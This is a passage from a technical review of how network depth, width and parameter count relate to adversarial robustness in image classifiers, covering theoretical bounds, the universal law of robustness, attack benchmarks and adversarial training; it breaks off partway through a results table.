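Zhu and colleagues derived the bound for lazy training, in which a network learns its task while its weights barely move from their initial values. Very wide networks approach this state in theory, but their sensitivity after training can still be far from its initial value. Khromov and Singh trained fully connected networks on a small task and tracked a lower bound on each network's Lipschitz constant. It grew 63-fold at a width of 256 and 40-fold at a width of 65,536.

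The bound is also only an upper limit. A low bound guarantees low sensitivity, but the true sensitivity may not rise when the bound does. One step of the proof uses results that require a width of at least order $dL^3$. For ten layers and CIFAR-10 images, that is about three million neurons per layer, far beyond the peak at 500.

Experiments provide better evidence for the peak. Zhu and colleagues trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10. At every depth, average sensitivity rose and then fell as width increased. It increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization. ResNet-34 was more sensitive than ResNet-18, and sensitivity peaked only faintly as width increased.

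Outside lazy training, the proof covers only two-layer networks with very small initial weights, early in training. In that case the bound falls steadily with width and has no peak. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 from such small weights still reached 92.1% accuracy, close to the 92.9% it reached with He initialization.

Random noise also typically changes a single score by only about $1/\sqrt d$ as much as the most effective attack of the same norm, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For 3,072 pixel values, the attack's effect is about 55 times larger, so a network with low average sensitivity can still be vulnerable to an attacker.

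### Bounds on which width and depth both hurt

Under NTK initialization, Zhu and colleagues convert the product bound of Huang and colleagues to

$$2^{(3L-5)/2}\sqrt m$$

Each hidden layer multiplies the bound by $2\sqrt2$, so ten more layers multiply it by about 33,000. The $\sqrt m$ comes from the last layer, whose weights do not shrink as the network widens.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found a much slower increase with depth. For networks whose weights stay close to their initial values, they bounded the gradient of the loss everywhere within a small distance of an image. The bound is of the order of $\sqrt{mL}$, where $m$ is width and $L$ is depth, so doubling either raises it by about 41%. They conclude that wider networks are naturally less stable. Their "perturbation stability" is the share of images whose label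 no perturbation within the limit can change, so a larger value is better, whereas a smaller value is better in Zhu and colleagues' usage.

Both results are also upper limits, and the $\sqrt m$ at initialization seems to come from the method of proof. Dirksen and colleagues scaled the weights the same way in a network with one output and found that the true Lipschitz constant did not depend on width once the network was wide enough. Their theorem covers only random weights, so training could still align the weights in a way that makes width matter.

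### The universal law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a network needs a great many parameters to be robust. They consider $n$ training examples with $d$ inputs each, whose labels are partly noise. If a network with $p$ parameters fits them more closely than the noise level, which means that it has memorized some of the noise, then

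$$\text{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out logarithms and a factor for how far the training error lies below the noise level.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of high-dimensional data that makes any function with a small Lipschitz constant take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. For an idealized distribution in 3,072 dimensions, a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 deviates from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million. Such a function is very unlikely to fit random labels of $-1$ and $1$. The chance that one fixed function fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/\text{Lip}(f)^2}$. A network with $p$ parameters can compute roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, $p$ must be at least about $nd/\text{Lip}(f)^2$, which rearranges to the law.

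For CIFAR-10, the number of parameters needed for smooth fitting is about

$$nd = 50{,}000 \times 3{,}072 = 153.6 \text{ million}$$

| Parameters | Lowest possible Lipschitz constant, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 50,000 (one per image) | 55 |
| 0.6 million | 16 |
| 35.7 million | 2.1 |
| 153.6 million | 1 |

The two middle rows correspond to the narrowest and widest of Zagoruyko and Komodakis's 40-layer networks. About $nd$ parameters are also enough in principle, because Bubeck and Sellke construct a smooth function that stores every training example and places a small bump at each one, which takes $n(d+1)$ numbers.

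These figures are rough for real images. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, and the relevant $d$ is probably much smaller. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier needs $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, using 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters. With the usual training set of 1.28 million images, the same dimension would give 51 million parameters, fewer than ResNet-152 has. Bubeck and Sellke warn that tightly clustered data can behave as if they had a higher dimension, so none of these numbers is a reliable threshold.

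The lower limit also depends on how the data are distributed. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to data in which extreme values are more common. The same lower limit holds as long as the parameter count, times a logarithm, is below about $61n$, or 3 million for CIFAR-10. Above that, the guarantee weakens to the order of $n\sqrt d/p$. For data assumed only to lie within a limited range, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves a lower limit of the order of $n^{1/d}$. For CIFAR-10 this is 1.004, which is almost no constraint.

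A Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because rescaling the scores changes it without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono et al., 2026) proves a version of the law that avoids this problem by using the distance from each image to the nearest point with a different label, averaged over all images. For a classifier that fits noisy labels, this average distance is at most of the order of $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$, so a large average distance again requires about $nd$ parameters. Because the bound is on an average, it does not just reflect a few unusually fragile images.

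### How the results fit together

| Result | What it limits | Effect of width | Effect of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Worst-case sensitivity, from above | Rises as $\sqrt m$ | Rises exponentially |
| Wu and colleagues | Sensitivity near an image, from above | Rises as $\sqrt m$ | Rises as $\sqrt L$ |
| Zhu and colleagues | Average sensitivity, from above | Rises, falls, then levels off | Depends on initialization |
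| Bubeck and Sellke | Worst-case sensitivity, from below | Falls as parameters increase | Falls as parameters increase |

Huang's and Wu's upper limits on sensitivity rise with network size, while Bubeck and Sellke's lower limit falls, so larger networks have a wider range of possible sensitivities. Depending on training, a wide network may be as fragile as a narrow one, or it may fit the data with a smoother function that the narrow one cannot represent.

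The results also describe networks at different stages of training. The upper limits apply to random weights or weights close to them, while the law applies only to networks that have fitted noisy labels, which a random network has not done. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the law sets no limit on a network's smoothness if training stops before the network starts to memorize noise.

The choice of when to stop training can matter more than network size. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that very wide networks in lazy training achieve the best possible rate of adversarial error if training stops early enough. For the same kind of network, the smallest-norm function that fits every training label exactly has an adversarial error that grows without limit.

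A network needs enough parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly, but having them does not guarantee robustness. Peter describes earlier work on random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns. By the measure used there, these models stay fragile at every size, while some lazily trained networks become robust at about $nd$ parameters. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that a smooth function that has fitted noise can have a low error on perturbed training images, but its error on perturbed test images cannot fall below the noise level.

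The law depends on the number of parameters, not on how they are arranged in layers, so the 16-layer and 4-layer networks from the earlier example, with 589,824 weights each, have the same lower limit of about 16 on CIFAR-10. Depth matters to the law only when weights can be arbitrarily large. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with very large weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proved that two-layer networks with the usual activation functions obey the law, up to a logarithm, however large their weights are.

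## Changed images and normally trained classifiers: what the measurements show

In theory, a larger network can be more or less sensitive to a changed image, so the effect of size has to be measured. Most classifiers learn only from ordinary images, and nearly all of these fail under a strong attack, whatever their size. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks with 0.5 million to 144 million parameters. Their strongest attacks used gradients, which show how each pixel affects the class scores. On almost every network, these attacks could change the predicted class of nearly any correctly classified image to one picked at random.

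Normally trained classifiers differ mainly in how small a perturbation is enough to fool them. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) tested a vision transformer against a combination of attacks. It withstood them on about 22% of images when each pixel value could change by 0.5 out of 255, on 0.06% when the limit was 2, and on none when it was 8. At the higher limits, an experiment would show no effect of network size, because small and large networks would all score close to zero.

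### Early experiments on depth and width

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) argues that classifiers are fragile when they are too inflexible for their task. Its example uses 2-by-2-pixel pictures that contain either a vertical or a horizontal line. Every pixel is also slightly brighter, by $a$, in the vertical pictures and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can label every picture correctly by adding up the pixels, but a brightness change with a norm of $2a$ is enough to make it mislabel a picture. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the line's direction, and making it mislabel a picture takes a perturbation with an average norm of 0.71, whatever the value of $a$. If $a$ is 0.05, the second classifier withstands a change about seven times as large on average, although both are 100%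 accurate.

Extra layers might add this kind of flexibility. Fawzi and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers on CIFAR-10, and stopped training early where necessary so that all three had an error rate of about 35%. For each of $m$ images $x_i$, they searched for the smallest perturbation $r_i$ that changed the label, and they measured robustness as

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\|r_i\|}{\|x_i\|}$$

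Adding a second layer increased robustness considerably, and adding a third increased it only slightly. In one-layer networks, the number of channels (feature maps) made almost no difference. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were equally fragile on ImageNet, where a perturbation with 0.3% of the image's norm was typically enough to change the classification.

A higher parameter count does not explain the benefit of the second layer. Each layer ends with a pooling step that halves the grid's width, so the final classifier has fewer inputs. If the convolutions preserve the grid's size, the networks with one, two and three layers have about 132,000, 98,000 and 137,000 parameters. Early stopping is a more plausible alternative explanation. The deeper networks may have reached the 35% error rate sooner, and Khromov and Singh found that networks become more sensitive as training continues.

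### Within and between architecture families

Su and colleagues measured the smallest change per pixel that sent an image to a randomly chosen class. Among the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, this change shrank as clean accuracy $A$ rose. With pixel values from 0 to 1, their fitted line is

$$\text{smallest change} = 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1 - A)$$

The line gives 0.038 for AlexNet (56.9% accuracy), 0.018 for ResNet-152 (77.8%) and 0.011 for NASNet (82.7%). AlexNet and ResNet-152 each have about 60 million parameters, but ResNet-152, which is deeper, was about half as robust.

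Within each family, however, deeper ResNets, DenseNets and Inception networks were slightly more robust to per-pixel changes than shallower ones. Robustness differed more between families, and Su and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than size. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness also held on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly, so easier test images for the less accurate networks do not explain it.

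Their data are less suitable for comparing depth across families because the table of networks gives the input image widths of three MobileNets (128, 160 and 224 pixels) as numbers of layers. The original MobileNet has 28 layers.

Tang and colleagues controlled the training better, using closely matched settings to train 49 standard networks on ImageNet. They also sampled about 1,200 networks from three supernets, which are large networks built so that parts of them can work as smaller networks. In most families, larger networks were more robust to adversarial perturbations and to common kinds of image damage. The main exceptions were lightweight designs such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, in which larger networks were not reliably more robust.

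EfficientNets were another exception. Larger ones were less robust to attacks with a limit on the change to each pixel value, but more robust to attacks with a limit on the total change. Tang and colleagues suspect the cause is image resolution, which rises with network size in this family. This would fit both results, since a limit per pixel value allows a larger total change in a larger image. When they varied only the resolution of the sampled networks, adversarial robustness also fell as resolution rose.

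A network's design or training method could matter as much as its size. WideResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3 have almost the same parameter count and clean accuracy, but under one gradient attack their robustness was 36.6% and 23.7%, respectively. Changing only the training algorithm of a MobileNet raised its robustness from 11.4% to 21.6%.

### Experiments that vary the number of layers

Tang and colleagues also used the supernets to vary depth while keeping the other design choices fixed, sampling 50 networks from each supernet. Adding layers to the last stage, the group of layers nearest the output, improved adversarial robustness in all three supernets. They found no clear relationship between robustness and either the depth of the other stages or total depth. The position of an extra layer may therefore matter more than the total number of layers, although each extra layer also added parameters.

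Juraev and colleagues found that in the VGG family, whose members have similar parameter counts, the induced error rate fell from VGG-11 to VGG-19, while the amount of noise in successful attacks stayed about the same. Adding batch normalization, which barely changes a network's size, raised the induced error rate by 3.9 percentage points under a one-step gradient attack and by 0.6 and 1.8 points under two stronger attacks.

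They also compared newer and older versions of two other designs:

| Network | Parameters | Induced error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 27.2 million | 73.3% |
| Inception V4 | 42.7 million | 48.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 55.8 million | 40.2% |
| MobileNet V3 small | 2.5 million | 92.3% |
| MobileNet V2 | 3.5 million | 97.6% |
| MobileNet V3 large | 5.5 million | 91.1% |

The larger Inception networks did better, but their design also changed with each version. Among the MobileNets, the smallest network did better than the middle-sized one, and within version 3, doubling the parameter count lowered the rate by only about one point.

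*From Attack to Defense* (2024) also reports a benefit from depth. Among ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, attacks on the deeper networks required more noise and more time. However, the study found that networks with more parameters tended to be more susceptible. The two findings are compatible because the networks with the most parameters, such as VGG-19, are often not the deepest.

Attack time is weak evidence of robustness, since a deeper network takes longer to run at every step of an attack. Even with this advantage, depth helped little in a study by Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*. They borrowed a method from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. The time $T$ until an attack succeeds takes the place of survival time,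 and the model has the general form

$$\ln T = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots + \text{noise}$$

Each $x$ is a property of the network or the attack, such as the number of layers. Raising $x_1$ by one unit multiplies the expected survival time by $e^{\beta_1}$, so a property with a coefficient near zero hardly affects survival time. *A Systematic Approach to Robustness Modelling for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, concludes that additional hidden layers lengthen training and bring little or no benefit under attack.

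Other experiments found no steady trend. *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* gives the accuracy of four ResNets on three kinds of medical image, with and without a gradient attack. The relative losses of accuracy work out as follows:

| Images | ResNet-8 | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 12.6% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 32.0% |
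| Skin photographs | 6.5% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| Retinal scans | 39.5% | 11.9% | 9.1% | 23.4% |

The shallowest network lost the least accuracy on X-rays and skin photographs, but the most on retinal scans. In *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019), the number of fully connected layers had no statistically significant effect, and the number of filters had only a slight effect.

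*Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise* (2020) reports an apparent threshold between ResNet-34 and ResNet-50. Under several kinds of repeated noise, ResNet-34 failed early while ResNet-50 continued to classify well. But ResNet-50 also uses a different type of block, which may explain the difference. The plotted results average only five samples.

*Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that depth makes networks more sensitive to changes in their input. It uses a susceptibility ratio, which measures how strongly a network magnifies such a change. In one set of experiments the ratio rose roughly exponentially with the number of layers, apart from a dip between 32 and 64 layers. In another set, and among trained ResNets, it rose much more slowly. The number of channels had little clear effect. As with a Lipschitz constant, a higher ratio does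 not necessarily mean more wrong labels. This could partly explain why depth appears harmful by this measure but mildly helpful in several of the attack experiments.

The same study describes a marked tendency toward robustness in networks with shortcuts. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey, 2020) offers a possible reason. It treats a network as an approximate way to describe an image with a few building blocks from a fixed collection. The description is more stable if no two blocks are very similar. More layers and shortcuts lower the minimum similarity that the architecture allows, but training may not reach that minimum. Inception-ResNet V2, which has shortcuts, had a lower induced error rate than Inception V4, which has none, but it also has 13 million more parameters.

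### A fit across 36 networks

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied much larger networks. They tested 36 classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks were black-box, meaning that they used no knowledge of a network's weights or gradients. There were six kinds of changed image:

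- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- semi-transparent patterns of circles laid over the image
- similar patterns of polygons
- objects cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
- 19 kinds of common damage, such as blur, noise and weather effects, at five strengths
- paintings, sketches and other artistic versions of the objects

Many of these changes are easy to see, but people can still recognise the objects. Six volunteers correctly labelled 93% of pictures under the densest version of one of the hardest polygon patterns, although they had only ten classes to choose from.

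Zimmerli and colleagues averaged the induced error rate over the six kinds and fitted a line to it. For a network with $p$ parameters, the fit is

$$\text{induced error rate} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} p$$

in percent. A tenfold increase in parameters thus goes with a rate about 13.4 points lower. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million parameters, and $\log_{10}$ of that is 7.41, so the line gives $141.18 - 99.2 \approx 42\%$. DINOv2-G, a vision transformer trained without labels, has 1.14 billion parameters, for which the line gives about 20%. Its measured rate was 10.3%, about half the fitted value.

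The table compares these two networks with DINOv2-S, the smallest DINOv2 network, and PaliGemma, a combined image and language network. The rows above the averages show the measured rates for each kind of change.

| | ResNet-50 | DINOv2-S | DINOv2-G | PaliGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 25.6 million | 22.8 million | 1.14 billion | 2.92 billion |
| Colour and brightness | 7.4% | 4.9% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
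| Circle patterns | 80.4% | 60.2% | 13.4% | 66.7% |
| Polygon patterns | 81.9% | 39.7% | 8.1% | 51.1% |
| New background | 19.7% | 21.6% | 10.7% | 19.5% |
| Common damage | 39.3% | 28.3% | 9.6% | 32.2% |
| Artistic versions | 56.5% | 40.7% | 17.9% | 15.1% |
| Measured average | 47.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% | 32.0% |
| Fitted line | 42.0% | 42.6% | 19.9% | 14.4% |

PaliGemma is the largest of the 36 networks, but its average is more than twice the fitted value. DINOv2-S has almost the same average with less than a hundredth of the parameters. ResNet-50 has slightly more parameters than DINOv2-S and a rate 15 points higher. The overlaid patterns account for 63% of the difference between ResNet-50 and DINOv2-G, so a different mixture of image changes could give a different slope.

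The line cannot continue indefinitely, since it reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters.

### Why the fit does not isolate size

Larger networks usually learn from more images. Among the 36 networks, the correlation between parameter count and number of training images was 0.59, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A line fitted to size alone may therefore include some of the benefit of more data. Zimmerli and colleagues addressed this with a second fit that includes the number of training images $n$:

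$$\text{induced error rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} n - 12.53\,\log_{10} p$$

In the second fit, which includes both parameter count and dataset size, a tenfold increase in parameters goes with a reduction of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data with a reduction of only 0.5. A fit to dataset size alone gave a reduction of 3.2 points for a tenfold increase in data, but most of that seems to reflect the larger networks that usually accompany larger datasets. The second fit still gives about 20% for DINOv2-G, so the number of images does not explain why that network did so much better than the line predicts.

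Zimmerli and colleagues obtained this fit by converting the two variables into uncorrelated combinations, fitting a plane to those, and converting the result back. This is equivalent to an ordinary regression on both variables if the fit uses both combinations. The fit adjusts for the number of images, but not for their quality, the architecture, the training method or the image resolution, all of which varied. For example, ViT-MAE has 112 million parameters and an average rate of 65.8%, while SwinV2-L has 198 million parameters and an average rate of 16.8%. Based on the fitted lines, the difference in size would account for only about three points of that 49-point gap.

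A fairer comparison pairs networks from the same family that were trained on the same images. In each pair below, the larger network has 3.5 to 3.8 times as many parameters as the smaller one.

| Pair | Smaller network | Larger network | Reduction per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B | 32.6% | 22.1% | 18.1 points |
| DINOv2-L and DINOv2-G | 12.6% | 10.3% | 4.1 points |
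| BEiT-B and BEiT-L | 28.6% | 21.0% | 13.7 points |
| ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/32 | 40.8% | 39.7% | 2.0 points |

The larger network did better in every pair, which suggests that size helps somewhat, but the benefit varied ninefold between pairs. The first pair, DINOv2-S and DINOv2-B, comes closest to isolating width, because in their standard designs both have the same number of layers and DINOv2-B is twice as wide. ViT-L/32 has twice as many layers as ViT-B/32 and is a third wider, but was hardly more robust. These two pairs provide no evidence that the benefit comes from depth, though neither is a controlled test. DINOv2's developers trained its smaller networks to imitate the largest one, which may have narrowed the differences within that family.

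Zimmerli and colleagues did not vary depth separately or use gradient-based attacks. They applied the same perturbations to every network, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits the weaknesses of one network. Networks can rank differently on these two kinds of perturbation. In Tang and colleagues' tests, large convolutional networks were the most robust to common image damage, while vision transformers were the most robust to the worst adversarial attacks. The fit is therefore evidence about visible changes that are not tailored to a particular network, and whether its slope holds for gradient-based attacks remains to be tested.

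### Patterns that act like triggers in clean networks

The toaster sticker of Brown and colleagues acts like a backdoor trigger in a network that nobody poisoned. A universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint noise pattern that causes errors on images from many classes, can have a similar effect. An attacker computes both from a trained network, so a defender who finds such a pattern can't conclude from it alone that someone planted a backdoor.

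Some patterns disrupt a clean network without any such fitting. The densest circle pattern of Zimmerli and colleagues made ResNet-50 misclassify 99.6% of the images it had previously classified correctly. This is an induced error rate, not a backdoor success rate. The same pattern was the most harmful for all four DINOv2 networks, but its effect fell steadily with network size, from 95.0% for the smallest to 26.6% for the largest.

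Architecture explains part of this vulnerability. The most harmful pattern tended to be the same within a family, so an attacker who knows only the family can often choose an effective one. Similarly, Su and colleagues found that a perturbation fitted to a single image and one ResNet nearly always fooled ResNets of other depths, but was often much less effective on other architectures. The exception was perturbations fitted to VGG networks, which also worked well on the other families. Depth therefore seems to have little influence on which perturbations a ResNet is vulnerable to.

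Training also affects robustness. BEiT-B and BEiTv2-B have nearly the same design and the same parameter count but were trained differently. A circle pattern harmed BEiT-B most, while a polygon pattern harmed BEiTv2-B most. Training on masked images can remove much of the weakness. On a ten-class test with a dense polygon pattern, an ordinary ResNet-50 was 26% accurate, while one that Zimmerli and colleagues had trained further on images with a related pattern was 87% accurate.

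## Depth and width when a network is trained against perturbations

After ordinary training, a classifier of almost any size has close to zero accuracy under a strong attack. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images, is the most effective general defence so far. It raises robust accuracy well above zero, which makes small and large networks easier to compare. It also adds training settings, and those that suit a small network may hurt the performance of a large one.

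### An inner search and an outer update

Adversarial training nests one problem inside another. For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, an inner search looks for the perturbed version with the highest loss $L$. An outer update then changes the weights $\theta$ to lower that loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\hat x_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\hat x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

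The inner search cannot try every perturbation, so it climbs in small steps. Huang and colleagues use the standard method, projected gradient descent:

$$x^{(k)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(k-1)} + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k-1)}, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value moves by $\alpha$. If a value has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original, $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings it back to the limit. On CIFAR-10 the usual settings are ten steps of $\alpha = 2/255$ and a limit of $\epsilon = 8/255$. A pixel value can therefore cross the whole permitted range in eight steps.

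Training repeats this cycle for each batch of images:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run the ten-step search on every image.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed images.
3. Adjust the weights once to reduce it.
4. Take the next batch and search afresh, because the change in the weights may have changed which perturbations are worst.

The search for perturbations adds a lot of computation to training. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that one update takes about as much computation as running the network 27 times, compared with three times for ordinary training. Researchers can therefore do fewer trial runs, especially with large networks.

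### Why robustness should take more capacity

A robust classifier has to give the right label throughout a small region around each training image, not just at the image itself. This can require a more complicated boundary between the classes than an ordinary classifier needs.

A made-up task with two-pixel pictures shows why resisting perturbations can require a larger network. Class A contains the pictures $(0.2,\ 0.4)$ and $(0.8,\ 0.4)$, and class B contains $(0.5,\ 0.5)$. A linear classifier can separate them by checking whether the second pixel is above 0.45. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.14, each picture becomes a square of possible pictures. The three squares do not overlap, but no straight line separates B's square from the other two. Any line with both A squares on one side also has everything between them on that side, including part of B's square. Choosing B when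 the first pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65 does separate them. A network can compute that rule with two hidden neurons, whereas the linear classifier has none.

Madry and colleagues made this argument about boundaries in 2018, in the paper that established adversarial training with a multi-step search. Wu and colleagues report that Madry's group also widened a ResNet by a factor of ten and found that clean and robust accuracy both improved significantly on CIFAR-10. In 2020, Xie and Yuille reported that robustness on ImageNet kept improving with depth, up to a network of 638 layers. The universal law of robustness, under which a smooth fit to noisy labels requires many parameters, also supported the use of larger networks.

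If robustness uses up capacity, adversarially trained networks should also be less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks with normally trained ones of identical architecture and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. This fits the capacity argument but does not prove it, since robustness and clean accuracy could also conflict for reasons that extra capacity would not remove.

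Later comparisons within one family mostly favour larger networks. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) tested ResNets and vision transformers on a robot-learning task, and in both families the largest version was the most robust. The RobustBench leaderboard includes two series of networks on CIFAR-10, both from 2021. Every network in the first series trained with one million additional computer-generated images, and every network in the second with 100 million. The robust accuracies below are measured against AutoAttack, the benchmark's ensemble of four attacks, and in most cases against further attacks as well. The parameter counts are calculated from the standard layer sizes.

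| Network | Parameters | Robust accuracy, 1 million generated images | Robust accuracy, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-106-16 | 415 million | 64.58% | |

In a WideResNet's name, the first number is the depth and the second is the width, as a multiple of a narrow base network. Robust accuracy rose at every step. Only the last step changed depth at constant width, and it added just 0.4 points with 36 more layers and 148 million more parameters.

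Improvements in training made a larger difference than any of these steps. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' WideResNet-34-10 and 57.81% for a 2022 network with the same architecture, both trained without extra data. Anyone comparing networks from different years could easily mistake the effect of better training for an effect of size.

### Wider networks need stronger regularization

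Wu and colleagues found that one training setting can hide most of the benefit of width. They write the training objective so that accuracy on clean images and resistance to perturbation appear as separate terms:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\, L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \max_{\hat x_i}\big(L(\hat x_i, y_i) - L(x_i, y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the increase in loss that the worst perturbation causes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the clean losses cancel and the formula becomes the standard one. TRADES, a popular variant from 2019, replaces the increase in loss with a measure of how much the predicted class probabilities change.

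Robust accuracy similarly has two parts, because an image counts towards it only if the network's label is both correct and stable. Wu and colleagues call a label stable if no perturbation within the limit can change it. A stable label can still be wrong, since a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly stable.

The experiments used 34-layer WideResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, at width factors of 1, 5 and 10, with each run repeated three times. The widest network has roughly 100 times as many parameters as the narrowest. The table shows the results for each width at $\lambda = 6$ and at the best $\lambda$ for that width.

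| Width factor | $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.26% | 69.33% | 47.81% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.44% | 68.27% | 54.45% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.90% | 67.25% | 54.18% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.78% | 71.92% | 48.01% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.59% | 72.00% | 55.61% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.21% | 72.04% | 56.43% |

At $\lambda = 6$, stability fell with width, and doubling the width factor from 5 to 10 did not improve robust accuracy. That value came from the original TRADES work, where it was tuned on the much smaller ResNet-18 and then applied to a wide network. With the best $\lambda$ for each width, the widest network had the highest robust accuracy. Tripling $\lambda$ to 18 raised that network's robust accuracy by 2.25 points.

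The three networks had nearly the same stability at their best settings, about 72%. The wider ones were more robust because more of their stable labels were correct.

The fall in stability at $\lambda = 6$ is also less harmful than it seems, because the widest network made fewer stable errors than the narrowest. These are wrong labels that do not change under perturbation, and their share is stability minus robust accuracy. It was 21.5% for the narrowest network and 13.1% for the widest, while the share of stable correct labels rose. The induced error rate, which counts only images that were correct to begin with, was 37.3% for the narrowest network and 36.2% for the widest. By that measure, the widest network was slightly less disrupted even at this unfavourable setting.

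The evidence that the best $\lambda$ rises with width is strongest for the wider networks. For the narrowest network, values of 6, 9 and 12 gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of each other, so its best value of 9 means little. With standard adversarial training in place of TRADES, the best values were 1.25, 1.75 and 2.0, from the narrowest network to the widest. Wu and colleagues tried no value above 2.0, so the widest network might have done better with a higher one. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, raising $\lambda$ from 6 to 18 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 30.48% to 32.98%.

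Trying six values of $\lambda$ on the widest network took 192 hours of GPU time, so Wu and colleagues devised a faster method. They tune a narrow network and record the ratio between its two loss terms at the end of training. While the wide network trains, an automatic rule adjusts $\lambda$ to maintain that ratio. This took 50 hours, including tuning the narrow network, and matched the robust accuracy of the full search.

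### Where the extra layers and channels go

Huang and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed the shape of the network. They started from WideResNet-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks. Each block has two convolutional layers, and the stages have 160, 320 and 640 channels. Because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, the last stage holds about three quarters of the network's 46 million parameters.

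One study first varied depth, giving each of a network's three stages one, three, five, seven or nine blocks. It trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 20-step attack. Some networks with more than 80 million parameters were less robust than some with 20 million. Among those with about 20 million, robust accuracy differed by around 6 percentage points depending on how the blocks were distributed among the stages.

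The standard design ranked 45th in robustness. The most robust network had nine, seven and one blocks in its three stages. It had 38 layers, four more than the standard design, but fewer parameters, at 22 million. The result is therefore evidence against extra parameters in the last stage, but not against depth in general.

Of 125 networks, the five most robust all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. That pattern is better evidence than the single best score, which is partly due to luck when so many networks are compared on one test set. When Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last raised it.

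Width had a similar effect. Cutting the last stage from a width factor of 10 to 4 raised robust accuracy from about 52% to 55% and reduced the network to 17 million parameters. Cutting it further, to 2, lowered robust accuracy. The last stage is still necessary, because removing it lowered robust accuracy by 2 points compared with the standard design. Reducing both the depth and width of the last stage brought no further gain, as none of 25 combinations of the best settings beat reducing width alone.

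Huang and colleagues then enlarged and shrank this improved shape as a whole, by multiplying all its widths by the same number:

| Width multiplier | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
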